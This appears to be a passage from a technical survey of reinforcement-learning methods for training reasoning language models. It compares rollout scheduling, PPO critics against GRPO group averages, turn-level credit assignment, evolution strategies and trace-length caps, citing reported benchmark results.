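Generation's share of step time also understates the effect of length, because the update slows down too. If longer traces doubled both generation and update time, the step would take almost twice as long but the share would hardly change. In Wu and colleagues' formula, the backward pass is a fixed multiple of generation, so the share does not depend on length. The rise from 49 to 58 per cent means generation took 0.96 times as long as the rest of the step on the base workload and 1.38 times as long on the longer one.

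Xiong, Payani and Fekri (2026), in *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling*, timed whole PPO steps with 32 rollouts per batch on a single machine with A100 GPUs. The time per step grew as they raised the cap on generation length. They add that the model gets no feedback until a trace is complete, so a long trace that goes wrong early still has to be generated in full before training can use it.

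### The longest rollout sets the pace

In *synchronous* training, the update cannot start until every rollout in the batch has finished. Suppose eight GPUs each generate one rollout of the algebra problem at 50 tokens per second. Seven produce the 500-token solution and finish in 10 seconds. The eighth produces the 20,000-token solution, which takes 400 seconds, and the other seven GPUs sit idle for 390 seconds while they wait for this late rollout, which engineers call a *straggler*. In total, the GPUs work for 470 of the 3,200 available GPU-seconds, or about 15 per cent of the time.

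Real batches have this shape. In the runs of Gao and colleagues, three-quarters of responses were shorter than about 1,100 tokens, while the longest reached the cap of 16,000 and were 25 to 32 times as long as the median. Although the cap puts these runs in the long regime, most of their rollouts were short, and a small minority determined how long each step took. Hu and colleagues found the same pattern in a ByteDance run that trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 128 GPUs, where in most steps a few responses reached the maximum length and most stayed far below it. The run completed 385 steps in 11 days, or about 40 minutes a step.

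Larger batches reduce gradient noise but make stragglers more likely. If one rollout in 500 reaches the length cap, a group of eight contains one 1.6 per cent of the time, while a batch of 1,024 contains one or more 87 per cent of the time. With the larger batch, raising the cap can nearly double the time of a typical step without changing the average length much.

Gao and colleagues reduce the waiting with *tail batching*, which puts slow prompts in separate training steps. The trainer starts 25 per cent more prompts than it needs, with 25 per cent more rollouts per prompt, and keeps the first to finish. The remaining prompts go into a queue, and when the queue is long enough, the trainer runs a step on them alone and lets them all finish. In a test with a 14-billion-parameter model on programming problems, five ordinary steps took 1.48 times as long as four short steps and one long one.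 With further optimisations, the full system trained 2.03 to 2.56 times as fast as veRL, a widely used training framework.

The update still uses only fresh rollouts. Gao and colleagues argue that the method changes only the order of the training prompts, but it also discards the slowest rollouts for each prompt. If it keeps the first eight of ten, the update leaves out the two longest attempts. When wrong answers tend to be longer, the remaining rollouts overstate the model's success rate. Their accuracy curves were nearly identical to those of ordinary training, so the effect was small in those runs.

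### Asynchronous training and policy lag

Asynchronous training removes the wait by having some GPUs keep generating traces while others compute updates from the finished ones. Gholipour and colleagues list one such system, AReaL, at 2.77 times the throughput of synchronous training.

Asynchronous training causes policy lag, which grows with the length of the trace. Suppose the trainer updates the weights every 100 seconds. A 500-token rollout takes 10 seconds and usually finishes before the weights change, while a 20,000-token rollout takes 400 seconds and spans about four updates. Long rollouts are therefore the most out of date, which is Gao and colleagues' main objection to asynchronous training. AReaL pauses unfinished rollouts at each update and resumes them with the new weights, so one trace can contain text from several versions of the model.

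A trainer can limit the lag, correct for it, or do both. Wei and colleagues limited the lag to four updates and also dropped a token from the gradient if its probability under the current model was less than half, or more than five times, its probability when it was generated. Another method in the survey, VCPO, remained stable with a lag of up to 128 updates by adjusting the learning rate to the number of rollouts that are still effectively useful. Gholipour and colleagues found no study that compares methods at the same lag, so nobody has established how much a given lag reduces accuracy.

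The gain is also limited by the synchronous system's idle time. Once generation and updates overlap fully, more asynchrony adds lag and saves almost nothing.

### Carrying unfinished rollouts over

Zhou and colleagues keep the batches separate but don't wait for the longest rollouts to finish. Their method, APRIL, requests 512 rollouts per step when it needs 256. Once 256 have finished, the trainer stops the others, stores their text, and resumes them in the next step before starting any new prompts. Unlike a hard length cap, this discards no tokens.

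In tests with 4- and 8-billion-parameter models on three sets of mathematics problems, tokens generated per second rose by 22.5 per cent on average. The gain was over 30 per cent with GRPO but about 10 per cent with DAPO. About 40 per cent of the tokens in a typical later step came from rollouts that an earlier version of the model had begun, and no rollout needed more than five versions to finish.

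Zhou and colleagues also report that accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose by 2.1 points on average, and they suggest that mixing old and new text makes the training data more varied. But most of that gain comes from two of the twelve comparisons, both with the smaller model on the same problem set, where accuracy rose by 8.2 and 12.8 points. The other ten range from −1.6 to +2.6 and average 0.4. The results are good evidence that carrying rollouts over did no harm at this lag, but weak evidence that it helps the model learn. In several runs without APRIL, responses suddenly grew to the length cap late in training and the reward fell, which did not happen in any run with APRIL.

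### Stopping rollouts early

Early stopping saves both tokens and waiting time by ending rollouts that look unlikely to succeed. A fixed length cap does this crudely. Gholipour and colleagues describe a more selective method, ESPO, which calculates a running score from the model's token probabilities during generation. When the score crosses a threshold based on a critic's predictions, generation stops and the rollout counts as a failure. ESPO cut the number of tokens generated by more than 20 per cent and raised accuracy.

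ESPO, unlike the other methods, also has a control that stops rollouts at random at the same rate. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME was 42.4 per cent with random stopping and 46.3 per cent with the score-based rule, so the gain came from choosing the right rollouts to stop, and not only from generating less text.

The method may stop a rollout that would have recovered. The 20,000-token algebra solution contains an abandoned substitution and an arithmetic slip, and a rule that reacts to errors might end it before the model corrects itself. The trainer would then penalise an attempt that would have succeeded, including the habit of checking that would have made it succeed. ESPO's measured rate of stopping rollouts that would have succeeded was 2.7 per cent. Agents are harder to judge early, because their reward may depend on the last few actions.

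### Drafting several tokens at once

*Speculative decoding* speeds up generation by having a small draft model propose the next few tokens, which the large model checks in one pass. The large model keeps the proposals before the first one it rejects, and replaces that one with its own token. Hu and colleagues stress that the output has exactly the same distribution as ordinary generation, so the method introduces no policy lag or bias.

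Speculative decoding works because a GPU that is generating few traces spends most of its time reading memory. Checking five drafted tokens in one pass takes little longer than producing one, since the GPU has to read the weights from memory either way. With many traces in parallel, the arithmetic already keeps the GPU busy, and checking drafts that the model then rejects can slow generation down. Speculative decoding is therefore most useful at the end of a synchronous step, when only a few unfinished traces remain.

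Reinforcement learning makes speculative decoding harder because the large model changes at every update, so an unchanged draft model predicts its output less and less accurately. Hu and colleagues retrain the draft model during each step on GPUs that have finished generating their rollouts. Their single-layer draft model was 2.4 times as fast as an ordinary small model with about the same number of weights, and their full system sped up training by more than 1.7 times. The drawbacks are mostly extra software, extra memory and the constant retraining. Some systems avoid the retraining by taking the draft from the previous rollout for the same prompt.

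### Which remedies depend on long traces

Speeding up generation helps more when generation takes up more of the step. Doubling its speed makes a run that spends 49 per cent of its time on generation 1.32 times as fast, and a run that spends 85 per cent of its time there 1.74 times as fast.

The time saved by carrying rollouts over and by tail batching depends more on the spread of lengths than on the average. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, the slowest rollout in the 50-tokens-per-second example finishes within about 20 seconds, so there is little waiting to remove. If every trace ran to about 20,000 tokens, there would also be few stragglers, although generation would still take a long time. Both methods help when most traces are short and the cap is high, as in the runs of Gao and colleagues.

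Early stopping helps mainly when traces are long, because a rollout of a few hundred tokens is nearly over by the time it is clearly failing. Speculative decoding can help at any length if few traces share a GPU, and this happens in every step when a few traces run much longer than the rest. Asynchronous training can also help with short traces when something other than the model is slow, such as an agent's commands or a program's tests. In Gao and colleagues' runs, scoring took 13 per cent of the time for code and 5 per cent for mathematics.

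Combining the remedies gives less than the product of their separate gains, because several remove the same idle time. For example, a system that already overlaps generation and updates has fewer idle GPUs on which to train a draft model. Papers that report speed-ups also seldom measure how much a model learns per dollar. Of the 80 methods that Gholipour and colleagues compared, only 12 reported both a cheaper way of generating rollouts and a reduction in the rollouts needed to reach a given quality.

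## Training comparisons: a critic, a group average or a search over weights

Even when rollouts run as efficiently as the hardware allows, a trainer can try to learn more from each one. A critic estimates the expected reward at every token, but it adds a second network whose estimates may be wrong. GRPO compares each rollout with its group's average, which needs no second network but gives every token in the rollout the same advantage. Evolution strategies search directly over the model's weights, without token-level gradients.

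### Why the group average replaced the critic

Early reinforcement learning on language models mostly used PPO with a critic. After DeepSeek-R1 achieved strong results with GRPO, most open-source developers dropped the critic. Wei and colleagues report that these developers cited simpler code and the same concerns about memory and accuracy that had motivated GRPO. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* estimates that a critic as large as the model roughly doubles memory use and the computation needed for optimisation.

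Replacing the critic with a group average, as GRPO does, is a good trade for short traces. Eight 500-token attempts at a problem take 4,000 tokens, and their average estimates the success rate with a standard error of at most about 0.18. A critic would have to predict the success rate more accurately than that to justify its extra compute. GRPO gives a wasted line in a correct answer the same advantage as the decisive one, but this matters less in a 500-token answer because it has few lines.

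### Extra rollouts from intermediate points

VinePPO (Kazemnejad et al., 2025) assigns credit to individual steps within a trace without a critic. The trainer picks an intermediate point in a finished rollout, samples several new continuations from there, and uses the fraction that succeed as the value of that point. A step's advantage is the value just after it minus the value just before. Suppose three of four continuations succeed from the point before the arithmetic slip in the algebra problem, and none succeed from the point after it. The slip then gets an advantage of −0.75, and the correct lines before it are not penalized for the error.

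Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, note that this kind of estimate avoids a learned critic but needs far more sampling. The number of extra tokens depends on how many points the trainer examines. With a point before every 50-token step and four continuations from each, a 500-token trace needs about 11,000 extra tokens, or 22 times its own length. A 20,000-token trace has 400 such points, with up to 20,000 tokens left to generate from each, and needs about 16 million extra tokens, or 800 times its own length. Examining only ten points in the long trace would reduce the extra tokens to 22 times its length, but each advantage would then cover 2,000 tokens, so credit would become coarser as traces grew.

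Longer traces also make each step's effect harder to measure. During a rollout, the chance of success moves from its starting value, say 0.5, to 0 or 1. Changes in a correct forecast are uncorrelated with one another, so their expected squares add up to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 however many steps there are. The typical change per step is therefore about 0.16 in a 10-step trace and 0.025 in a 400-step one, although a single mistake can account for most of the total. Estimating a value near 0.5 from four continuations gives a standard error of 0.25, and reducing that error to 0.025 would take 400 continuations per point. The errors are random and average out, but only over many rollouts.

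### Why a fixed λ fails on long traces

A critic avoids the extra sampling because it produces a value at every token in one pass over the text. PPO struggles on long traces because of how it uses those values. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), Yuan, Yue and colleagues attribute the failure to the critic's training. The arithmetic of λ shows why the critic matters much more on long traces.

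The actual reward's weight in the advantage at token $t$ is $\lambda^{H-t}$, so it fades with the distance to the end. On average the estimate looks about $1/(1-\lambda)$ tokens ahead before it hands over to the critic. For λ = 0.999 that is 1,000 tokens, which is longer than the whole 500-token solution but a twentieth of the 20,000-token one. The VAPO rule that Wei and colleagues adopted is

$$\lambda(H)=1-\frac{1}{\alpha H}.$$

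The look-ahead is now $\alpha H$ tokens, a fixed multiple of the trace length. When a fraction $f$ of the trace remains after a token, the real reward has a weight of about $e^{-f/\alpha}$ at that token, whatever the trace length. The table shows the weight at the first token.

| Rule for λ | 500 tokens | 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| fixed at 0.95 | 8 × 10⁻¹² | effectively zero |
| fixed at 0.999 | 0.61 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
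| adaptive, α = 0.1 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| adaptive, α = 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| adaptive, α = 1.5 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

With α = 0.5, λ is 0.996 for the short trace and 0.9999 for the long one. This small difference determines whether the early tokens of a long trace are trained mainly on the checker's reward or on the critic's predictions. In the second case, if the critic predicts roughly the same value throughout the early text, as critics sometimes do, the differences between neighbouring predictions are close to zero or random, and so are the early tokens' advantages.

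A second λ controls what the critic learns. If it is below 1, the critic's target at an early token consists largely of its own later predictions, so mistakes in those predictions can spread backwards. *Decoupled* advantage estimation sets this second λ to 1, so that the critic always learns from the real outcome, while the model's λ can still be set separately. Wei and colleagues used both corrections, so their comparison with GRPO tests PPO in a form designed for long traces.

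### PPO against GRPO at different batch sizes

Wei and colleagues compared the two methods in more than 1,200 training runs, of which 96 used language models. Both methods had the same objective and starting model but computed advantages differently. The main variables were the batch size and α, which sets how much PPO relies on its critic. The short-trace setting was the mathematics task, capped at 4,096 tokens, and the long-trace setting was the terminal agent, with up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens of context.

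Each mathematics score below is an average over five test sets, and each terminal score is an average over Terminal-Bench 2.1 and a lighter set of terminal tasks. Before training, the models scored 20.0 in mathematics and 18.0 on the terminal tasks.

| Setting and batch size | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics, 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
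| Mathematics, 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics, 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics, 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics, 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal, 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal, 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal, 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

The best PPO variant leads by 2.7 and 1.9 points at the two smallest mathematics batches, and by 4.7 and 5.9 at the two smaller terminal batches. At the largest batches, GRPO ties with the variants that rely lightly on the critic. In mathematics, it beats the variant that relies heavily on the critic (α = 0.1) at batch sizes of 1,024 and above. The theory predicted this pattern, because a larger batch averages out GRPO's noise but cannot correct a critic's systematic errors.

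Some of PPO's lead at small batches may come from how the batches were split across prompts. PPO took one rollout per prompt, while GRPO needs at least two. At a batch of 4, GRPO used two prompts with two rollouts each, and at a success rate of one half, both groups would be degenerate in a quarter of the updates. The selection of training problems also helped GRPO at larger batches. Wei and colleagues kept only problems that a related model solved between one and four times out of five, which makes degenerate groups of 16 rare.

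In the terminal tasks, the critic saved a lot of compute at small budgets. PPO with α = 0.5 and a batch of 128 scored slightly higher than GRPO with a batch of 512, and took an estimated 91 GPU-hours compared with GRPO's 342. The 91 hours leave out about 50 for pretraining the critic, which all the PPO runs shared. Adding all 50 to this one run gives 141, still under half of GRPO's total. The estimates also leave out the processors that run the agent's commands. Their use rises with the number of rollouts, so counting it would favour PPO. At a batch of 2,048, GRPO reached the same score as PPO with 18 to 29 per cent less compute.

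Each terminal setting had only one training run. The error margins come from testing the same trained model eight times, so they don't include variation between runs. In mathematics, where each setting had three runs, scores at the smallest batch varied by one to two points between runs. If terminal runs vary by a similar amount, a lead of 4.7 or 5.9 points is probably real, but the gaps between the two PPO variants are weak evidence that either is better.

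The critics were given information that may not always be available in training. In mathematics they read the reference solution, and in the terminal tasks the hidden tests and the target state of the computer. This does not bias the gradient if the extra information is independent of the model's next token, given the text so far. In mathematics the extra information made surprisingly little difference. At the last token the informed critic explained 97 per cent of the variation in reward, compared with 53 per cent for a critic without the solution, yet accuracy on the validation problems never differed by more than 0.9 points. Near the start of a response the two critics predicted almost equally well. The better predictions at the end of a trace probably helped so little because the model had already chosen nearly all its tokens by then.

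Longer traces seem to make the critic more valuable. GRPO needed a batch of 2,048 to catch up with two PPO variants on the terminal agent, against 256 or 1,024 in mathematics. This is weak evidence about length, because the two settings differed in other ways and the batch sizes rose by factors of four. The control tasks do isolate length. In Pendulum, GRPO led PPO with α = 0.1 from a batch of 4 at a horizon of 5, from 256 at a horizon of 25 and only from 65,536 at a horizon of 200. In HalfCheetah at a horizon of 200, both lightly bootstrapped PPO variants still led at the largest batch. These networks are tiny, so the direction of the effect is more likely to carry over to language models than its size.

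PPO with λ = 1 scored within 0.004 of PPO with α = 1.5 in every control task, on a scale from 0 to 1. At λ = 1 the critic is only a baseline, so most of its benefit in these tasks came from a baseline that changes along the episode, and bootstrapping added little.

### Critics far from the outcome

Liu and colleagues tested whether an ordinary PPO critic could tell a good action from a bad one in the middle of a long episode, which Wei and colleagues did not check for their critics. They used ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. From a partly finished episode, they sampled several candidate actions and played each one out several times to estimate its true value. They then measured how often the critic ranked a pair of actions in the same order as these estimates.

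The critic did worst at the decisions furthest from the end. Its predictions explained less of the variation in reward there, and its ranking of actions was close to chance. The ranking improved unevenly during training. Some of its weakness at early decisions may come from how it was measured. An early action usually changes the chance of success only a little, and a handful of play-outs cannot reliably order two nearly equal actions, so even a perfect critic would seem to guess. The drop in explained variance is harder to explain this way. Liu and colleagues count the horizon in game steps, so their result does not show how a critic performs 20,000 tokens into a single mathematics answer.

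The proposed remedy, SCALE, gives the critic a second output that predicts whether the task will eventually succeed. An action earns credit for raising that prediction. The trainer multiplies this credit by a reliability weight between 0 and 1, then adds the result to the usual advantage. The weight is the product of two measures of how far the predictions beat a constant guess. If both measures are 0.4, the weight is 0.16, so a mediocre predictor has little influence.

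Liu and colleagues report that SCALE raised success rates by up to 4.1 points over the methods they compared it with. But with a pass-or-fail reward and no discounting, the ordinary critic already predicts the chance of success, so the two outputs have the same target. SCALE should therefore help most when tasks give partial rewards or the trainer discounts later rewards.

Their baselines also complicate the case for critics. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, plain PPO succeeded on 54.4 per cent of ALFWorld tasks and GRPO on 72.8. On WebShop the figures were 51.5 and 56.8. Wei and colleagues found the opposite ranking for terminal agents at small batches, using a critic pretrained for 250 updates and a λ that adapted to length. The model, tasks and batches also differed, so we don't know which of these differences matters. Together, the results suggest that a critic can beat the group average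 on long episodes, but that a standard PPO set-up often will not.

### A critic read from the model's own states

A separate critic is expensive, and *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* offers a cheaper substitute called POISE. Its starting point is the noise measurement mentioned earlier, in which one rollout from each of many prompts gave a calmer gradient than eight rollouts from each of a few. Take a batch of $B$ rollouts with $m$ per prompt. Write $V_w$ for the variance among gradients from the same prompt and $V_b$ for the variance between the mean gradients of different prompts. Then

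$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g_B)=\frac{V_w+m\,V_b}{B}.$$

If $V_b$ is a tenth of $V_w$, moving from one rollout per prompt to eight raises the variance by 64 per cent. Both arrangements in the measurement used baselines computed beforehand from eight separate rollouts of each prompt, so baseline quality could not explain the difference.

The formula also suggests that the penalty for large groups should shrink as traces lengthen, because the noise within a prompt grows with the number of tokens and the variation between prompts need not grow as fast. If $V_w$ were forty times larger and $V_b$ unchanged, eight rollouts per prompt would be only about 2 per cent noisier than one. The measurement still showed a consistent gap when long responses were allowed, so the variation between prompts must have been sizeable there.

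POISE trains a *probe*, a linear regression, to predict the reward for a prompt from numbers that the model computes anyway. The inputs are the model's internal states at the end of the prompt and at the end of its reasoning, and its uncertainty about the tokens it wrote. The probe adds almost no compute.

Setting a baseline from the states of the same response that the trainer wants to judge can stop the model from learning. A probe that recognised every right answer from its states would predict 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one, so every advantage would be zero. POISE therefore samples two rollouts per prompt and uses the states of each to set the baseline for the other. In a test with Qwen3-4B on mathematics, the average score was 50.1 with this swap and 40.7 when each rollout supplied its own baseline. The untrained model scored 25.8. PPO with a full-size critic scored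 49.3, so the small probe did at least as well in this test.

With Qwen3-4B, POISE averaged 58.1 over 17 benchmarks, 15 of them in the six subjects of its training data. DAPO with eight rollouts per prompt averaged 56.8, and a method that took two rollouts and used each one's reward as the other's baseline averaged 56.4. With a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the three methods averaged 49.9, 48.0 and 48.3 respectively. The two-rollout method did about as well as DAPO, as one would expect if varied prompts make up for a poor baseline.

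POISE assigns one baseline to a whole response, so it does not assign credit to separate parts of a long trace. The POISE paper leaves token-level credit and long agent tasks to later work.

### Credit for each turn without a critic

Agent episodes are already divided into turns, and several methods assign credit turn by turn. They keep GRPO's group average and adjust each turn's advantage up or down.

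*ProCAP* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate language model with fixed weights to judge each turn. The judge reads the task and up to five earlier turns, then assigns three labels: whether the turn followed the task's requirements, used what the agent had already learned, and made progress. Simple programs also flag crashes and repeated failures. Fixed rules convert the labels into a numerical credit. Suppose the task is to remove a song from every playlist, and the agent deletes it from one but loses track of another playlist it had already seen. The turn gets +0.5 for progress and −0.6 for misusing known information, for a credit of −0.1. A turn that breaks a core requirement gets at most −0.9, whatever else it achieved.

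The trainer centres these credits within the group and adds them to GRPO's advantages. Turns therefore receive different credit even when all eight episodes fail, so the model can still learn from the group. But the judge's credits are then the only signal, and any mistakes in them directly affect training. Averaged over three sets of agent tasks, ProCAP scored 4.1 points higher than GRPO with a 4-billion-parameter model and 9.9 points higher with a 9-billion-parameter one. Rewarding intermediate steps can also do worse than rewarding outcomes alone: with the smaller model, the strongest competing method that rewarded steps scored 5.9 points below ProCAP, which puts it behind plain GRPO.

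*AgentOPSD* (Li, 2026) does not use a judge. During training only, a second copy of the model receives a hint with useful sub-goals for the task. If the hint makes the agent's action more probable, the method treats that as evidence that the action helps. It uses this evidence to update a running estimate of success, which starts at the group's success rate. The method adds the evidence to the estimate's log-odds, so the same evidence moves an estimate near 0.5 more than one near 0 or 1. One unit raises an estimate of 0.50 to 0.73, but an estimate of 0.95 only to 0.98. The trainer then scales up the advantage of turns that moved the estimate towards the actual result and scales down the others.

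The scaling never changes an advantage's sign, so a harmful turn in a successful episode still earns a reward, though a smaller one, and a degenerate group still provides no training signal. On ALFWorld, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded on 89.1 per cent of tasks, compared with 81.2 for GRPO and 88.4 for an earlier method that used hints without the running estimate. Updating the estimate at every token instead of every turn lowered the success rate to 85.9 per cent.

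Li also reports that success falls as tasks need more turns, by 2.91 points per extra turn under GRPO and by 0.54 with the new method. This is what we would expect if shared advantages do most harm in long episodes. But the slopes come from only six types of task, which differ in kind as well as in length, so they are weaker evidence about the effect of length than they appear.

### Evolution strategies

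All the methods so far explore by letting the model pick tokens at random, and each random pick adds a noisy term to the gradient. *Evolution strategies* explore by changing the weights instead. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, make 30 copies of the model at each update and add a little random noise $\varepsilon_n$ to the weights of copy $n$. Each copy answers the training problems and receives a score. After rescaling the scores to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which gives $z_n$, the trainer moves the weights towards the noise of the better copies:

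$$\theta\;\leftarrow\;\theta+\eta\,\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}z_n\,\varepsilon_n,$$

where $N$ is the number of copies and $\eta$ is the step size. Nothing in the formula refers to single tokens. The copies always write their most probable next token, so one draw of noise fixes an entire answer, whether it has 500 tokens or 20,000. The sum contains one random vector per copy, and a longer answer adds no terms to it. The update also needs no backward pass, which saves a great deal of memory.

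The noise depends instead on the number of weights, and a language model has billions. Earlier researchers therefore expected evolution strategies to fail at this scale, and used populations of 10,000 or more on networks with a few million weights. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, explain how 30 copies can be enough. Most directions in weight space barely affect the task. Along those directions the updates are a random walk, and after $T$ updates of a model with $d$ weights its expected squared length is

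$$\mathbb E\|\theta_T-\theta_0\|^2\approx\frac{\eta^2\,T\,d}{N}.$$

With their settings (a step size of 0.00075, 30 copies and about four billion weights), the formula gives a distance from the starting point of 87 after 100 updates and 173 after 400. They measured 87.3 and 173.0. So nearly all the movement is random drift, and in a simple linear case at most about eight billionths of an update's squared length lies along the true gradient. GRPO moved the weights only about a hundredth as far.

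Even so, the accuracy was similar. Hoy and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on four tasks with 200 examples each. After 300 updates, evolution strategies scored 78.6 per cent on Countdown, an arithmetic game, against 74.5 for GRPO, and 74.0 per cent on mathematics, against 68.8. They also led on chemistry and reading comprehension. But the drift harmed general knowledge. When the model learned the four tasks one after another, with 100 updates on each, its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell by 3.7 points with evolution strategies and rose by 0.8 with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, it gained 2.2 points with evolution strategies and lost 1.3 with GRPO.

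Qiu and colleagues found much larger leads for evolution strategies, which beat PPO and several versions of GRPO on Countdown with all seven models they tried. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached 60.5 per cent with evolution strategies, compared with 43.8 per cent for the best reinforcement learning run. They tuned PPO and GRPO separately for each model but kept one setting for evolution strategies. However, in the loss-weighting experiments, He and colleagues reached 81.1 per cent on Countdown using plain GRPO with a model of the same family and size. The versions of the task and the training budgets may differ, but the gap suggests that the reinforcement learning runs in Qiu and colleagues' comparison were far from the best these methods can do.

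In mathematics, Qiu and colleagues capped answers at 3,000 tokens and compared their three checkpoints with three published models trained by reinforcement learning. On 500 competition problems, their checkpoints scored between 76.6 and 80.6 per cent and the published models between 78.0 and 80.6. The published models used different recipes and, in one case, different data, so the comparison supports no conclusion stronger than a rough tie.

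The follow-ups disagree about how useful the method is. In *Hyper-ES*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) see the random walk as a reason not to search over all the weights. They first run GRPO for seven steps on each of several slices of the training data, then use an evolution strategy to search for the best mix of the resulting changes. For their smallest model, this reduces the search to 960 numbers. Both this method and ordinary GRPO changed only small add-on matrices, and the mixture beat ordinary GRPO by up to 1 per cent with 10 per cent fewer gradient steps. The gain is modest, and the search still relies on GRPO to find the useful directions.

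*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares evolution strategies with GRPO at an equal number of arithmetic operations, which allowed 32 perturbed copies of the model for every 8 GRPO responses to a prompt. GRPO improved single-attempt accuracy more on average, but evolution strategies did better on the chance that at least one of 16 or 32 attempts succeeds. After training on grade-school problems, the GRPO-trained model fell below the untrained model on both of these multiple-attempt measures in 15 of 18 comparisons, apparently because it concentrates on fewer ways of solving a problem.

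Ba and colleagues' explanation is that copies with different strengths cover more problems than one average model does. If one copy solves a problem 10 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent, one attempt from each succeeds at least once 55 per cent of the time, while two attempts at the average rate of 30 per cent succeed at least once 51 per cent of the time. This advantage belongs to the group of copies, and the single model that training produces keeps it only if the update preserves enough of the differences between them. Ba and colleagues attribute forgetting to overfitting on small training sets rather than to long drift itself, and they found general abilities largely intact under suitable settings.

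Qiu and colleagues suggest that evolution strategies should perform better relative to reinforcement learning as traces lengthen, because their noise does not build up token by token, though they note that direct evidence for this explanation is still missing. Most tests have used short traces. Qiu and colleagues capped their mathematics runs at 3,000 tokens, and Gu and colleagues capped theirs at 1,024 or 6,144. Skipping the backward pass also saves a smaller share of the time when traces are long. In the 24,000-token baseline of *The Markovian Thinker*, generating a batch took 170 seconds and the backward pass took 70. If the perturbed copies generated text at the same speed, replacing that backward pass with four times as many rollouts, as in the matched comparison of Ba and colleagues, would increase the time per update from 240 seconds to about 680.

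## Training comparisons: capping, lengthening or shortening the trace

Critics, group averages and evolution strategies work with traces of whatever length the model produces. A trainer can also change the length by capping rollouts, raising the cap as the model improves, or making the reward depend on how much the model wrote.

### What a cap does to the reward

Because a cut-off rollout normally scores 0, training with a cap of $M$ tokens raises

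$$J_M=\Pr(\text{the answer is correct and } L\le M),$$

which can differ a lot from the chance of a correct answer. Suppose the trainer caps the algebra problem at 16,000 tokens and samples eight rollouts. Three reach the right answer in a few thousand tokens, four give wrong answers, and the eighth is the 20,000-token solution, which stops at the cap while still on course. GRPO gives it an advantage of −0.77, the same as the four wrong ones, and applies that to all 16,000 tokens.

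In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, both already fine-tuned on a stronger model's long traces. They capped traces at 16,000 tokens and gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The traces grew until many hit the cap, and training accuracy fell, at some points to almost zero. The share of cut-off traces then levelled off below 100 per cent. Yeo and colleagues interpret this as the cap acting as a hidden length penalty. The cap can have this effect without an explicit penalty term, because subtracting a baseline turns a cut-off trace's reward of 0 into a negative advantage.

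Trainers differ in how they treat rollouts cut off at the token limit. *MiroMind-M1* (2025), a report on mathematical models, describes counting them as failures so that the model learns to be concise. In *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025), responses lengthened quickly once the limit rose to 24,000 tokens, and the trainers left the cut-off ones out of the loss to avoid punishing them unfairly. The developers of another model, Skywork-OR1, also tried leaving them out but dropped the practice. According to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it brought no benefit in the later stages of training, when the limit typically reached 32,000 tokens.

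Masking unfinished rollouts also changes what the model learns. If the baseline is computed only from finished rollouts, the gradient points towards higher accuracy among those rollouts but does not discourage exceeding the length limit. The model could then raise that accuracy by finishing only the problems that are easy for it.

A cap well above the average response length avoids most of this trouble. The same survey reports that Light-R1 capped responses at 24,000 tokens and their length settled at about 9,000, while DAPO capped them at 16,000 and their length settled at about 5,000. Both caps were roughly three times the average length.

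### Raising the cap in stages

High caps on trace length slow training because a few long rollouts can hold up a whole update. In DeepScaleR, Luo and colleagues reduced the compute needed early in training by starting with a cap of 8,000 tokens, then raising it to 16,000 at update 1,040 and to 24,000 at update 1,520. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 28.8 per cent before training to 43.1 per cent after. The run took 3,800 A100 GPU-hours and cost about $4,500.

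Luo and colleagues compare this with an estimate of at least 70,000 GPU-hours, a ratio of 18. The estimate is for repeating DeepSeek-R1's recipe on a model of the same size, with a context of at least 32,000 tokens and about 8,000 updates. That run would differ from DeepScaleR in the number of updates and the starting model as well as in the cap. If DeepScaleR finished by about update 2,000, fewer updates alone account for a factor of four, which leaves a factor of about 4.6 for shorter traces and every other difference. Staged caps probably reduced compute substantially, but by much less than a factor of 18.

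It is equally hard to attribute the accuracy gain to the schedule, because there was no control run and the batch doubled from 1,024 to 2,048 rollouts when the cap first rose.

DeepScaleR's first cap, 8,000 tokens, probably taught its model to write less as well as saving compute. *ExpThink* (Bian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the same starting model's answers averaged about 12,000 tokens on the 2024 AIME and 4,600 on an easier test, MATH-500. Under the cap, a large share of attempts at hard problems must therefore have scored 0 for length alone. *MiroMind-M1* treats the shortening as a benefit. Its 32-billion-parameter model wrote much shorter responses than Skywork-OR1's preview model of the same size, with little difference in accuracy, and its developers loosened the cap later for problems that needed longer responses.

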